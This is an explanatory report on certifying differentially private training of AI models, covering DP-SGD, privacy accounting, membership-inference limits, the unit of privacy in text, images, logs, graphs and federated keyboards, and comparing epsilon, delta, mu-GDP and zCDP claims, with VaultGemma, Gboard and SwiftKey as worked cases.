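# Certifying Differentially Private Training of AI Models Across Different Kinds of Data

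## What a differential privacy claim says about a trained model

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one piece of its input data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics computed from confidential databases. Removing names from data had proved to be weak protection. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes how researchers identified the Massachusetts governor's medical records by matching "anonymous" records against voter rolls, and identified Netflix subscribers by comparing viewing histories with a public film database.

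A trained model can also expose private data. Language models can repeat passages of their training text word for word. An attacker can sometimes tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and if the data came from one clinic's patients, this reveals that the person was a patient there.

Developers who train with DP state their protection in two numbers, epsilon and delta. For Google's language model VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) claims an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). DP limits probabilities, but outsiders easily mistake it for a stronger guarantee. NIST, the US standards agency, which finished guidelines for evaluating DP claims in March 2025, gives the example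 of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database, which DP does not guarantee.

### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm, here a training program that turns a dataset into model weights. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one unit of privacy, which for VaultGemma means one sequence. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

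P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any outcome someone might care about, such as "all models that complete this sentence with my phone number". Suppose training without the phone number produces such a model with probability one in a million. At epsilon 2, training with the number can do so with probability at most about 7.4 in a million plus delta, because e² is about 7.4. The condition covers every ordered pair of neighbours, so the bound also holds with the two datasets swapped. If epsilon and delta were both zero, the data would have no influence on the model, so training would be pointless.

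The probabilities come from random choices inside the algorithm, so an algorithm without randomness cannot satisfy the definition except in trivial cases, as Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) note in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*. The probabilities do not depend on assumptions about the data or what the attacker already knows, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker has other databases.

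*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) explains delta by describing the worst algorithm that the definition allows: for each record, with probability delta, it outputs something that reveals the record. With n records, an attacker then expects to identify δn of them, so the usual advice is to keep delta far below 1/n. VaultGemma does not seem to follow that advice. Its 13 trillion training tokens, cut into sequences of 1,024, make roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so δn is about 1.4. This is less serious than it would be for the worst-case algorithm, because VaultGemma was trained with Gaussian noise, and where the bound with epsilon 2 fails, a looser bound still holds.

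A privacy claim must also define what it means for two datasets to "differ in one unit". They may differ because someone adds or removes a record, blanks one out (VaultGemma's rule), or replaces one with another. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a guarantee under replacement roughly twice as strong as one with the same epsilon under either of the other two rules.

### Composition and post-processing

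Two properties of the definition make private training possible. The first is composition, the rule for adding up privacy loss when an algorithm uses the same data repeatedly. Dwork and Roth use two queries to show why the losses must be added. One counts the people in a medical database who have the sickle cell trait, and the other counts the people with the trait who are not named X. Each query looks harmless, but subtracting one exact answer from the other reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

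Basic composition adds the privacy parameters of each step, so if each of k steps is (ε, δ)-DP, the whole is (kε, kδ)-DP. This bound is far too pessimistic for model training. Ten thousand steps at ε = 0.01 each would add up to 100, a meaningless guarantee. A stronger theorem, which Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) restate in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, lowers the total to about 5.8 in exchange for adding 10⁻⁵ to δ. The total is lower because the privacy losses of separate steps partly cancel and will almost never all reach their maximum together. The paper also gives the exact worst case for any number of steps.

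Composition covers everything a developer does with the private data, including building a tokenizer from it and trying twenty learning rates to pick the best.

Post-processing a differentially private output cannot weaken its privacy guarantee, provided that the processing does not use the original data again. Google published VaultGemma's weights, and anyone who downloads them can probe, compress or fine-tune the model without weakening the guarantee for the original training sequences. The guarantee does not cover new data used in fine-tuning.

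### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly picks a batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the error changes as the weights change), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nothing in this process limits how much a single unusual example can change the weights. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) modified the process to create DP-SGD, now the standard private training algorithm.

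1. Each of the N training examples enters the batch independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the expected batch size.
2. The program computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch and clips it: if its length exceeds a threshold C, the program scales it down to length C. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
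4. It divides by L and moves the weights against the resulting noisy average.

Clipping has to come before summing so that one example, however unusual, can shift the sum by at most C. Noise proportional to C can then hide that shift. Everything after the noise is added is post-processing, so if the noisy gradients are private, the weights computed from them are too.

VaultGemma, for example, used a noise multiplier of 0.614, so a sequence that lands in a batch can shift the sum by up to 1.6 standard deviations of the noise (1/0.614). That noise alone would protect the sequence poorly. Most of the protection comes from the sampling. The expected batch held 517,989 of some 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering any one step. Over 100,000 steps it took part about four times, and the attacker does not know in which steps.

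The privacy accountant is software that turns such settings into a guarantee. It takes the sampling probability, the noise multiplier, the number of steps and a chosen delta, and calculates epsilon. It uses neither the training data nor the finished model, so a published epsilon is calculated from the settings rather than measured from either.

The calculation tracks the privacy loss, which for an outcome o is the logarithm of P[M(D) = o] / P[M(D′) = o]. The loss is random because the outcome is random. For each step, the accountant of Abadi and colleagues bounds α(λ), the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × loss), at many values of λ. It then adds the bounds across steps for each λ. Using these totals as α(λ), it converts them into a guarantee by taking the smallest value of exp(α(λ) − λε) as delta.

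With a sampling probability of 1%, a noise multiplier of 4, 10,000 steps and a delta of 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained an epsilon of about 1.26. The strong composition theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run, so the improvement came entirely from the proof. A general theorem has to allow for the worst mechanism with a given epsilon and delta at each step, and Gaussian noise on a random sample accumulates much less privacy loss than that worst case. VaultGemma's team used a later accountant that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss.

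### What an attacker can achieve

Epsilon becomes easier to interpret as a limit on a guessing game. An attacker receives the output of M and must decide whether a particular record was in the training data. The false positive rate, a, is the chance of answering "yes" when the record was absent. The true positive rate is the chance of answering "yes" when it was present. Kairouz and colleagues proved that M is (ε, δ)-DP exactly when every such test, on every pair of neighbours, satisfies both of these conditions:

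false positive rate + e^ε × false negative rate ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε × false positive rate + false negative rate ≥ 1 − δ

The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. Setting delta to zero and rearranging gives a ceiling:

true positive rate ≤ min( e^ε · a, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − a) )

For an attacker who tolerates one false accusation in a hundred, it works out like this:

| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest true positive rate at a = 1% |
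|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

An attacker trying to pick out 1,000 sequences from VaultGemma's training data, mixed with 1,000 others, can expect to find at most about 74 of them while wrongly flagging ten of the others. Blind guessing would find about ten. At epsilon 8, the same attacker could find nearly all 1,000 without violating the guarantee.

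The ceiling applies even to very strong attackers. Abadi and colleagues allow for one who knows the training procedure, holds the weights and perhaps controls all the other training records. Real attackers usually have less knowledge and control. The table also describes the worst algorithm compatible with each epsilon, and DP-SGD has a better trade-off between the two error rates. The 99.97% figure is therefore not a forecast of what a real attack would achieve. But an epsilon of 8 alone rules out almost nothing at this false positive rate. This matters because, according to Ponomareva and colleagues, deep learning usually works with values up to 10, whereas the usual choice for simple database statistics is below one.

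### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the finished model

A proof sets an upper bound on privacy loss. Whatever the attacker does, the true epsilon is no larger than the accountant's figure. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that this holds only if the code does what the mathematics assumes. The accountant reports the same figure even when miscalibrated noise or faulty sampling has made it false.

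An attack gives a lower bound on epsilon. Suppose a membership test reaches a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 1%. By the ceiling above, e^ε must be at least 20, so the true epsilon is at least 3.0, and a claim of 2 is wrong. In practice, auditors estimate both rates from a finite number of trials, so their lower bound holds at a stated confidence, such as 95%. A failed attack is weaker evidence. If the best lower bound is 0.4 and the claim is 2, the true value may lie anywhere between them, or even above 2 if there is a bug that the attack does not exploit.

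Examining one finished model can't establish whether its training was differentially private. The definition compares two probability distributions over models, one for each neighbouring dataset, and a set of weights is a single draw from one of them. The same weights could come from a private algorithm or a non-private one. The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* presents it as a core insight of differential privacy that privacy has to be a property of the process, since any criterion applied to the output alone will be flawed.

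VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, exact or approximate. This is what one would expect if the DP claim is true, but a low rate can have other causes. Memorisation rates had also fallen from one generation to the next in earlier Gemma models, none of them trained with DP, as Google changed the architecture and training recipe.

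A single model can still be strong evidence against a privacy claim. Suppose an auditor plants a random sixteen-digit number in one training sequence, and the finished model returns it when prompted once. A model that had not been trained on the number would have about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of returning it. If the number was in the training data, VaultGemma's guarantee limits that chance to barely above delta, or about one in nine billion. This is so unlikely that anyone who saw it happen should stop believing the guarantee.

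### Three meanings of "certified"

People who call a model's privacy certified may have any of three statements in mind.

Part of a differential privacy claim is that the training algorithm satisfies the stated epsilon and delta. The mathematics and the code determine whether this is true, even when nobody knows the answer.

Another claim is that the claimed epsilon falls below a limit set by a regulator, customer or company. Checking this is easy once the limit exists, but choosing the limit is hard and can't be derived from a theorem. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) calls the choice of epsilon "a social question", complicated by privacy losses that accumulate over a lifetime in many databases.

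The third meaning, that the people in the data are safe from the harm they fear, goes beyond what DP was meant to guarantee. In Dwork's example, a smoker named Mary faces higher insurance premiums after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums rise because of the finding, whether or not she took part in the study, so DP does not prevent this harm. DP also does not establish whether people consented to the use of their data.

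A model can reveal what people wanted to keep private even when its training algorithm satisfies the claimed epsilon and that epsilon is within the limit. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same language model many times on the same invented author profiles. They varied the batch size, learning rate and number of steps, and set the noise each time to give the same epsilon and delta. They then asked the models which genre each author wrote in. At epsilon 8, some versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 named more than 80% of the genres and others named almost none, although all of them had learned the task well. Hu and colleagues conclude that epsilon cannot be used for certification, in the sense that one model passing a leakage test at some epsilon does not guarantee that another model with the same or a smaller epsilon would pass.

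The result does not contradict the mathematics. The guarantee sets an upper limit on how much one record can influence a model, and the actual influence can differ widely between models under the same limit. The dataset in that comparison had also been expanded fourfold by paraphrasing, so the same fact about an author could appear in several records, while the guarantee limited the influence of only one.

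## Finding out who or what is protected in each kind of data

Real datasets often contain several records about one person, like the author profiles in Hu and colleagues' experiment. People send many emails, return to hospital for more scans and carry the same phone every day. Readers can therefore learn little from a published epsilon without knowing the unit of privacy and how many units one person's data can span.

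Even specialists can misunderstand which unit a guarantee protects. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a data release whose confusing statement about its unit led DP researchers to believe that the guarantee was weaker than claimed, until its authors clarified it. A small unit can also make protection look stronger than it is. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a social media platform that protects single messages instead of senders. The platform can declare a low epsilon while someone who sends many messages a day remains badly exposed.

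### Reading the unit from the training procedure

In DP-SGD, the protected unit is whatever the program clips as one object. If the program clips the gradient of each row in a batch, the guarantee covers one row, even if the announcement implies more. If it averages the gradients from all of one person's sampled data before clipping, the guarantee can cover the person. A reviewer also needs to know how many clipped objects one person can supply and whether the program enforces a cap.

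A cap on each person's contribution needs an identifier that links records to people, and identifiers are imperfect. Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, point out that a web cookie does not always identify one person. Someone who opens a new private browser session before each visit to an embarrassing website looks like many users, so a per-cookie guarantee gives the most cautious people the weakest protection. Caps also conflict with data minimisation, because the developer has to keep identifiers that it could otherwise delete.

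### How the neighbour rule changes the number

Two developers can protect the same unit and still report different epsilons for the same training run if they define neighbouring datasets differently. They may use add/remove, zero-out (blanking a record) or replacement. Zero-out keeps both datasets the same size, which avoids some technical complications.

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a norm of at most C, so adding, removing or blanking one record shifts the sum of gradients by at most C. Replacing a record can shift the sum by up to 2C, because the new gradient may point in the opposite direction from the old one. The same amount of noise therefore gives a weaker privacy guarantee when neighboring datasets differ by a replacement.

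To convert a zero-out guarantee, treat a replacement as two steps: blank the old record, then fill the blank with the new one. Applying the definition twice gives

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

VaultGemma's epsilon of 2.0 under zero-out thus becomes at most 4.0 under replacement, and its delta rises from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the other direction, an epsilon of 2 under replacement implies an epsilon of 2 under zero-out if a blank counts as a permitted replacement, but it does not generally imply an epsilon of 1.

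The law sometimes restricts which datasets can be compared. The US Constitution requires exact state population totals, so, as Bailie and colleagues explain, the protection does not cover census datasets with different totals. Adding or removing one resident would change a total, so the compared datasets must be the same size.

### Text

A text corpus may be one very long stream of words, and the developer decides where a record begins and ends. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that the sequence length, normally just a performance setting, then determines what the guarantee means, so the same epsilon and delta protect something substantially different at 32 tokens than at 128. In machine translation experiments, *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) compared sentences of at most 64 to 128 tokens with whole conversations of up to 1,700 tokens, and found that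 sentence-level privacy protected less.

Protecting an author is harder still, because some authors write far more than others. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used emails from employees of the energy company Enron. The median sender had two training records, the average was 13.2 and the maximum was 5,049. An epsilon set per email would give the median sender a meaningful privacy guarantee, but not the sender with 5,049 records.

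Chua and colleagues therefore protected each sender as a unit, using two methods. The first kept at most k emails per sender and added enough noise to protect a group of k emails. The second sampled senders, averaged the gradients from each sender's emails and clipped the average. Both methods reduced accuracy. With ten emails per sender and group protection at epsilon 8, a small GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 28.5, compared with 19.5 without privacy. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Their other dataset, of book summaries, did not include author names, so they had to protect each book instead.

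### Images, tables, logs and graphs

In medical imaging, the protected unit could be a slice, a scan or a patient, since a CT scan consists of many slices and a patient may have many scans. If a hospital keeps at most four scans per patient, an epsilon of 2 per scan gives a bound of 8 per patient. Without a cap, no single bound applies to all patients. Those with long illnesses tend to have the most scans, so a per-scan guarantee protects them least. A developer who has patient identifiers can avoid this by combining each patient's gradients before clipping.

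A row in a table does not always represent one person. In a table of hospital admissions, a row may be a visit, so a patient with ten visits has ten rows. The US Census Bureau's demonstration data used a person as the unit of protection, with an epsilon of 12.2, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. The unit can also be smaller than a row. Label DP protects only one column, such as a diagnosis, and treats the others as public. Amin and colleagues object that if the public columns predict the diagnosis well, a patient may have little deniability at any epsilon.

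For location and activity logs, developers often protect a user-day, meaning everything one person did on one day. Facebook's statistics on changes in mobility used an epsilon of 2 per user-day, and Apple has collected device data with epsilons from 2 to 16 per user-day. An epsilon of 2 per day adds up to a bound of 60 over 30 days, so the stated protection covers a secret visit on one day but not a home address, which shows up every night. Neither company's figures describe a trained model, but a model trained on such logs would raise the same problem. Microsoft has described protecting a longer period, with an epsilon of 4 for everything a user contributes in six months.

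In a graph such as a social network, the protected unit can be an edge (one friendship) or a node (one person with all their friendships). Someone with 300 friends has 300 edges, so an epsilon of 0.1 per edge guarantees only an epsilon of 30 for the person. Protecting nodes is difficult because a graph neural network partly uses neighbours' data to make predictions about each node. One person's data therefore enters the gradients of all their friends, and clipping each gradient to C does not limit that person's total effect to C. The training method has to limit how many gradients one person's data can enter, or add more noise.

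### Keyboards trained across phones

A keyboard model learns from what people type, and each person types thousands of words. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) argued that protecting single examples was therefore not enough, and that converting such a guarantee into one for users would result in a prohibitively large privacy loss. Its training method instead protected all of a user's data together.

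*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trains language models for its keyboard, Gboard. Each phone trains on its own text and sends back one update, which the program clips as a whole. The protected unit is a device, which is the same as a user only for people with one device.

The team reports the guarantee as rho, the parameter of a DP variant called zero-concentrated DP (zCDP). A smaller rho again means a stronger guarantee. With the same noise multiplier and minimum of 6,500 phones per round, rho was 1.86 for the model in Portugal and 0.45 for the model in Brazil. Portugal had an estimated 830,000 devices, each of which could take part up to eight times, while Brazil had 16.6 million, with a limit of three. For a group of devices, rho grows with the square of the group's size, so each bound is four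 times as large for a person with two phones.

Google has since tightened control over how often each device takes part in training, though the unit of protection is still the device. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted data to protected server hardware, and the server plans when to use each upload. For an English model, this cut the maximum number of times one device could take part over 5,000 rounds from eight to three. In a live test, the best model from the new system had a rho of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model, with no meaningful change in typing speed.

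In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) claim to apply user-level DP for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard, with a target epsilon of 14 and a delta of 10⁻⁸. Some users had about 67,000 sentences and others only 20. The program sampled all sentences with equal probability but allowed each user to appear only once per batch.

That rule limits a user's effect on one batch, but not how many batches the user enters. Each batch held about 64,000 of the 280 million sentences in the smaller training set. At that rate, a user with 67,000 sentences would be in nearly every batch, and a user with 20 sentences would be in about one in 200. For an epsilon of 14 to cover both, the privacy accounting has to use the heavy user's rate. The formula the paper quotes divides the batch size by the size of the training data, which gives the rate for a single sentence. If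 the accounting also used that rate, the epsilon of 14 does not hold for the heaviest users.

### VaultGemma in full

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google sampled documents and then arranged them into these sequences, so what the guarantee means for a document depends on how Google carried out both steps.

Google packed short documents together into sequences. Blanking a sequence removes everything in it, so the guarantee covers a short document along with the rest of its sequence. Removing only that document would change the sequence, which counts as a replacement, with an epsilon of up to 4. The guarantee doesn't cover long documents in the same way, because Google split them across several sequences. It also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, but fewer than three times for most sources. *VaultGemma* states that repeated sequences count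 as separate units.

Suppose that k sequences contain the same secret. Let D₀ be the data with all of them, and blank them one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Write P_i for the probability that training on D_i gives an outcome in S. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ, P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₂ + δ, and so on. Substituting each inequality into the one before gives

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) · P_k + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

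The sum in brackets equals (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). A group of k sequences therefore has an epsilon of kε and a delta of δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For VaultGemma, this gives:

| Sequences with the secret | Epsilon | Delta | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.8% |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | over 99.99% |
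| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | no useful limit |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 | no limit |

At three sequences, the protection against a membership test is nearly gone. From 13 sequences, the delta exceeds 1, so the bound provides no guarantee, since a probability can never exceed 1. Thirteen sequences hold roughly 10,000 English words, which a regular blogger can write in a few months. A document that fills two sequences and appears seven times in the training mixture takes up 14. Copies of the text on other websites can add to the count.

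The formula is pessimistic because it covers the worst possible algorithm with the stated epsilon and delta. Chua and colleagues note that researchers have proved tighter group bounds for DP-SGD. These would probably help with VaultGemma, because each sequence enters batches so rarely that the chance of any two of seven copies ever sharing one is about 0.35%. The copies therefore rarely combine into one large shift, and mostly give the secret more chances to take part, about 29 instead of four. Anyone with suitable accounting software could calculate the tighter bound from the published settings.

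Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* is fairly candid that the privacy guarantee covers individual sequences. It says that if a private fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain relevant information, the model will generally be able to provide it. "Essentially" slightly overstates the protection, since an epsilon of 2 lets the probability of an answer rise up to 7.4-fold. The announcement adds that user-level protection would be a better choice where data maps clearly to users. The *VaultGemma* product page makes a looser claim, that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance". Privacy laws generally protect people, and working out a person's protection from a guarantee for 1,024-token sequences requires knowing how many sequences concern that person.

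The memorisation test found no memorised text in VaultGemma, even when it counted passages that differed from the training data by up to 10%. This is some evidence about text from repeated documents, where the formula no longer gives a useful guarantee, because the sample of about a million passages could include such text. VaultGemma also used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2, so the later changes that reduced memorisation in non-private Gemma models do not explain its result.

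However, zero in a million is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as three in a million. If the sample represented all 12.7 billion sequences evenly, about 38,000 of them could still be extractable. Google spread the sample across different corpora rather than targeting the most repeated text, where the risk should be highest. The test also looked only for near-verbatim continuations, so a model could pass it and still answer a question about someone's illness in different words.

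### Secrets in other people's records

Even a perfect guarantee for each author would not fully protect the people they write about. If three of Anna's friends discuss her divorce by email, her secret is in their records. *User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models* (2022) points out that user-level DP does not protect the sensitive entities mentioned in the training text.

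According to Ponomareva and colleagues, Hannah Brown and colleagues argued in 2022 that neither DP nor scrubbing the data fully reflects the privacy expectations of the people whose text trains language models. Suitable units to protect are hard to find in text, the line between public and private is blurred, and whether a disclosure is harmful depends on its context.

The same problem arises in data other than language. Suppose a disease is so contagious that either everyone in a household of ten has it or no one does. A statistician publishes the number of cases with Laplace noise, a standard kind of random noise, scaled to give an epsilon of 1 per person. The true count is 0 or 10, so an attacker who guesses that everyone is ill when the published number exceeds 5, and that no one is ill otherwise, will be right more than 99% of the time, even though the guarantee holds for each record.

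In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala generalised this worry in their "no free lunch" theorem, proving that no method can both guarantee privacy and release useful information without assumptions about how the data arose. DP makes no such assumptions, so it can't guarantee that an attacker learns nothing about a person.

Defenders of DP reply that its guarantee never covered this. Bailie and colleagues, citing Kifer and Machanavajjhala, say that no data release can protect absolute privacy, and that DP protects otherwise unavailable information that a person's own data can reveal. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of 13 privacy experts took a similar position on synthetic tables, agreeing to count attribute disclosure only for people in the dataset. The panel held that penalising accurate predictions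 about anyone else requires a broader ethical framework.

This reply is convincing for facts about populations, such as the link between smoking and cancer. It is much less convincing for Anna, because her divorce is a fact about one person that the model can learn only from a few specific records. "Her own contribution" also has no clear meaning when other people wrote the words. The group formula still helps if someone can count the records. With three emails and an epsilon of 0.5 for each, the bound for the secret is 1.5, however closely the emails are related. Correlation weakens the guarantee by a factor that depends on the number of records, which nobody knows for web text.

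### Public data before private training

Some training data gets no protection. Developers often pretrain a model on public text or images without DP and then fine-tune it with DP on sensitive data. The published epsilon covers only the fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues pretrained Gboard's models on public web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training. Abouelenin and colleagues started SwiftKey's model on web pages and Twitter posts.

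Ponomareva and colleagues cite an image classifier that reached 32.4% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark when trained from scratch with differential privacy at epsilon 8, compared with 76.8% for the same model trained without it.

In a 2022 position paper, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticized the practice of pretraining models on public web data before training them with DP. Their main objection is that text on the web can still raise privacy concerns. People post things about others, or expect only a few readers, and calling a model "private" after it has learned from such text could erode trust in DP. They also doubted that standard benchmarks show how well public pretraining helps with sensitive data, which may look nothing like the web. They warned that the largest pretrained models are too big for people's own devices, so users would have to send their private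 data to someone else's servers.

The last two objections mostly don't apply to the keyboards, because their models are small enough to run on phones and both companies tested them on real typing. The first still applies. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend public pretraining but urge care in choosing the "public" data. The usual defence is that the guarantee is true as stated because it covers only the private data. That defence works if the claim names the data it covers. For example, it is accurate to claim "epsilon 14 for typing data, no guarantee for web pages and tweets", but not to call the result "a private model".

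*VaultGemma* supports the critics, warning that private fine-tuning alone can create a false sense of security because a model may already have memorised personal information, which the later training does not erase. Google therefore applied DP to all of pretraining, which made the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size.

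Smaller pieces of a pipeline can fall outside the guarantee too. SwiftKey's developers chose a 20,000-word vocabulary partly by counting words in users' typing, a step that needs its own privacy accounting. Gboard's guarantee excludes a modest amount of hyperparameter tuning. VaultGemma uses the non-private tokenizer of earlier Gemma models, so its epsilon of 2.0 does not cover any influence that training text had on the tokenizer.

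## Putting claims with different parameters on one scale

Two developers can protect the same unit under the same neighbour rule and still publish epsilons that readers cannot compare directly if they use different deltas. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Gaussian noise in which an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ is more private than an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

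Bailie and colleagues divide every DP claim into five parts, one of which is epsilon. Three others specify which datasets are possible, which of these the guarantee compares, and what counts as one unit. The fifth is the method of measuring how far apart two output distributions are, which includes delta and the variants of DP that some developers use instead of epsilon and delta.

### One algorithm, many epsilons

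An algorithm that adds Gaussian noise has a different smallest epsilon for each delta, and the smaller the delta, the larger that epsilon. The full set of these pairs is the algorithm's privacy profile. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) compare judging an algorithm by one pair to studying an elephant from a single hair.

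Developers often set delta based on dataset size, which makes claims harder to compare across kinds of data. A hospital with 10,000 patients might choose 10⁻⁵, while VaultGemma's developers, with billions of text sequences, chose about 10⁻¹⁰. If the hospital's model and a text model had the same protection, the text model would have the higher epsilon because its delta is smaller. No rule fixes delta, so a developer can also choose a larger one to report a smaller epsilon.

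### Trade-off curves and mu-GDP

Privacy claims with different parameters can be compared by how much attack success they allow. A trade-off curve f gives, for each false positive rate a, the lowest false negative rate that any membership test can reach. An algorithm satisfies f-DP if no test on any pair of neighbouring datasets can do better than f. Software can convert the curve into the privacy profile and back without losing information.

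An (ε, δ) pair on its own gives a curve made of straight lines, the ones behind the ceiling on true positive rates at the start of this report. Gaussian noise gives a smooth curve that usually lies well inside those lines. Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su proposed describing such curves with one number, mu. Imagine that the attacker sees a single number from a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is 0 if the record was absent and μ if it was present. An algorithm is μ-GDP if detecting membership is at least as hard as telling these two cases apart. In symbols,

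f(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ)

highest true positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise once, μ is the largest shift one unit can cause divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Over several releases, the squares of the mus add up, so a hundred releases at μ = 0.1 give a total of 1.

The formula from mu to epsilon and delta is

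δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

Take μ = 1. An attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate answers "yes" when the number exceeds 2.33. If the record was present, the number centres on 1 and exceeds 2.33 about 9.2% of the time, and no attack can beat that. The formula turns this one guarantee into many different pairs:

| Delta | Epsilon | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives, from the pair alone | Actual limit |
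|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 | about 80% | 9.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 | 99.3% | 9.2% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.8 | 99.7% | 9.2% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.5 | 99.9% | 9.2% |

The third column gives limits for the worst algorithm that satisfies each pair, so they are valid but far too high for this algorithm. Choosing a smaller delta makes the claim look weaker even though the algorithm is the same.

According to a lemma in *Counting on Dummies* (2026), epsilon approaches μ²/2 + μ√(2 ln(1/δ)) as delta shrinks. This formula overestimates epsilon at ordinary values, giving 5.3 instead of 4.4 for μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but it shows why epsilon rises slowly as delta falls. Reducing delta from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ doubles the logarithm, which multiplies the second term by about 1.4.

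Kifer and colleagues warn that people often misread delta as the chance that the privacy loss exceeds epsilon. In the same example, with μ = 1 and an epsilon of 4.38, that chance is about 5.2 in 100,000, roughly five times the delta of 10⁻⁵. In the conversion formula, delta is that chance minus a second term, which here is 4.2 in 100,000.

Delta limits the chance of an infinite privacy loss, meaning an outcome that one dataset can produce and its neighbour cannot. Gaussian noise rules out such outcomes, but readers cannot tell this from a published (epsilon, delta) pair, because every pair with a positive delta allows them.

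### Rényi DP and zero-concentrated DP

Before software could calculate whole trade-off curves, researchers looked for measures of privacy loss that were easy to add up over thousands of training steps. Rényi DP limits an average of the privacy loss that gives extra weight to large losses. For an order t above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_t = (1/(t − 1)) · ln E[e^((t − 1) × loss)]

where E is the average over the algorithm's random outcomes. An algorithm satisfies (t, r)-Rényi DP if D_t is at most r for all neighbours. This is nearly the quantity that Abadi and colleagues tracked in the first DP-SGD accountant. Zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), the variant behind Gboard's figures, requires D_t ≤ ρt at every order. The rhos of successive releases simply add.

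A simple formula from Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), converts rho to epsilon for a given delta. Later formulas give smaller epsilons, so two developers with the same rho and delta can publish different epsilons if they use different formulas.

For a plain Gaussian mechanism, which adds Gaussian noise to a result without random sampling, μ = √(2ρ). Google trains Gboard's models with DP-FTRL, an algorithm built from such mechanisms, so the relation should hold for them. It puts the keyboard models on the attack scale, with one device as the unit:

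| Gboard model | Rho | Mu | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1.86 | 1.93 | 35% |
| Brazil | 0.45 | 0.95 | 8.4% |
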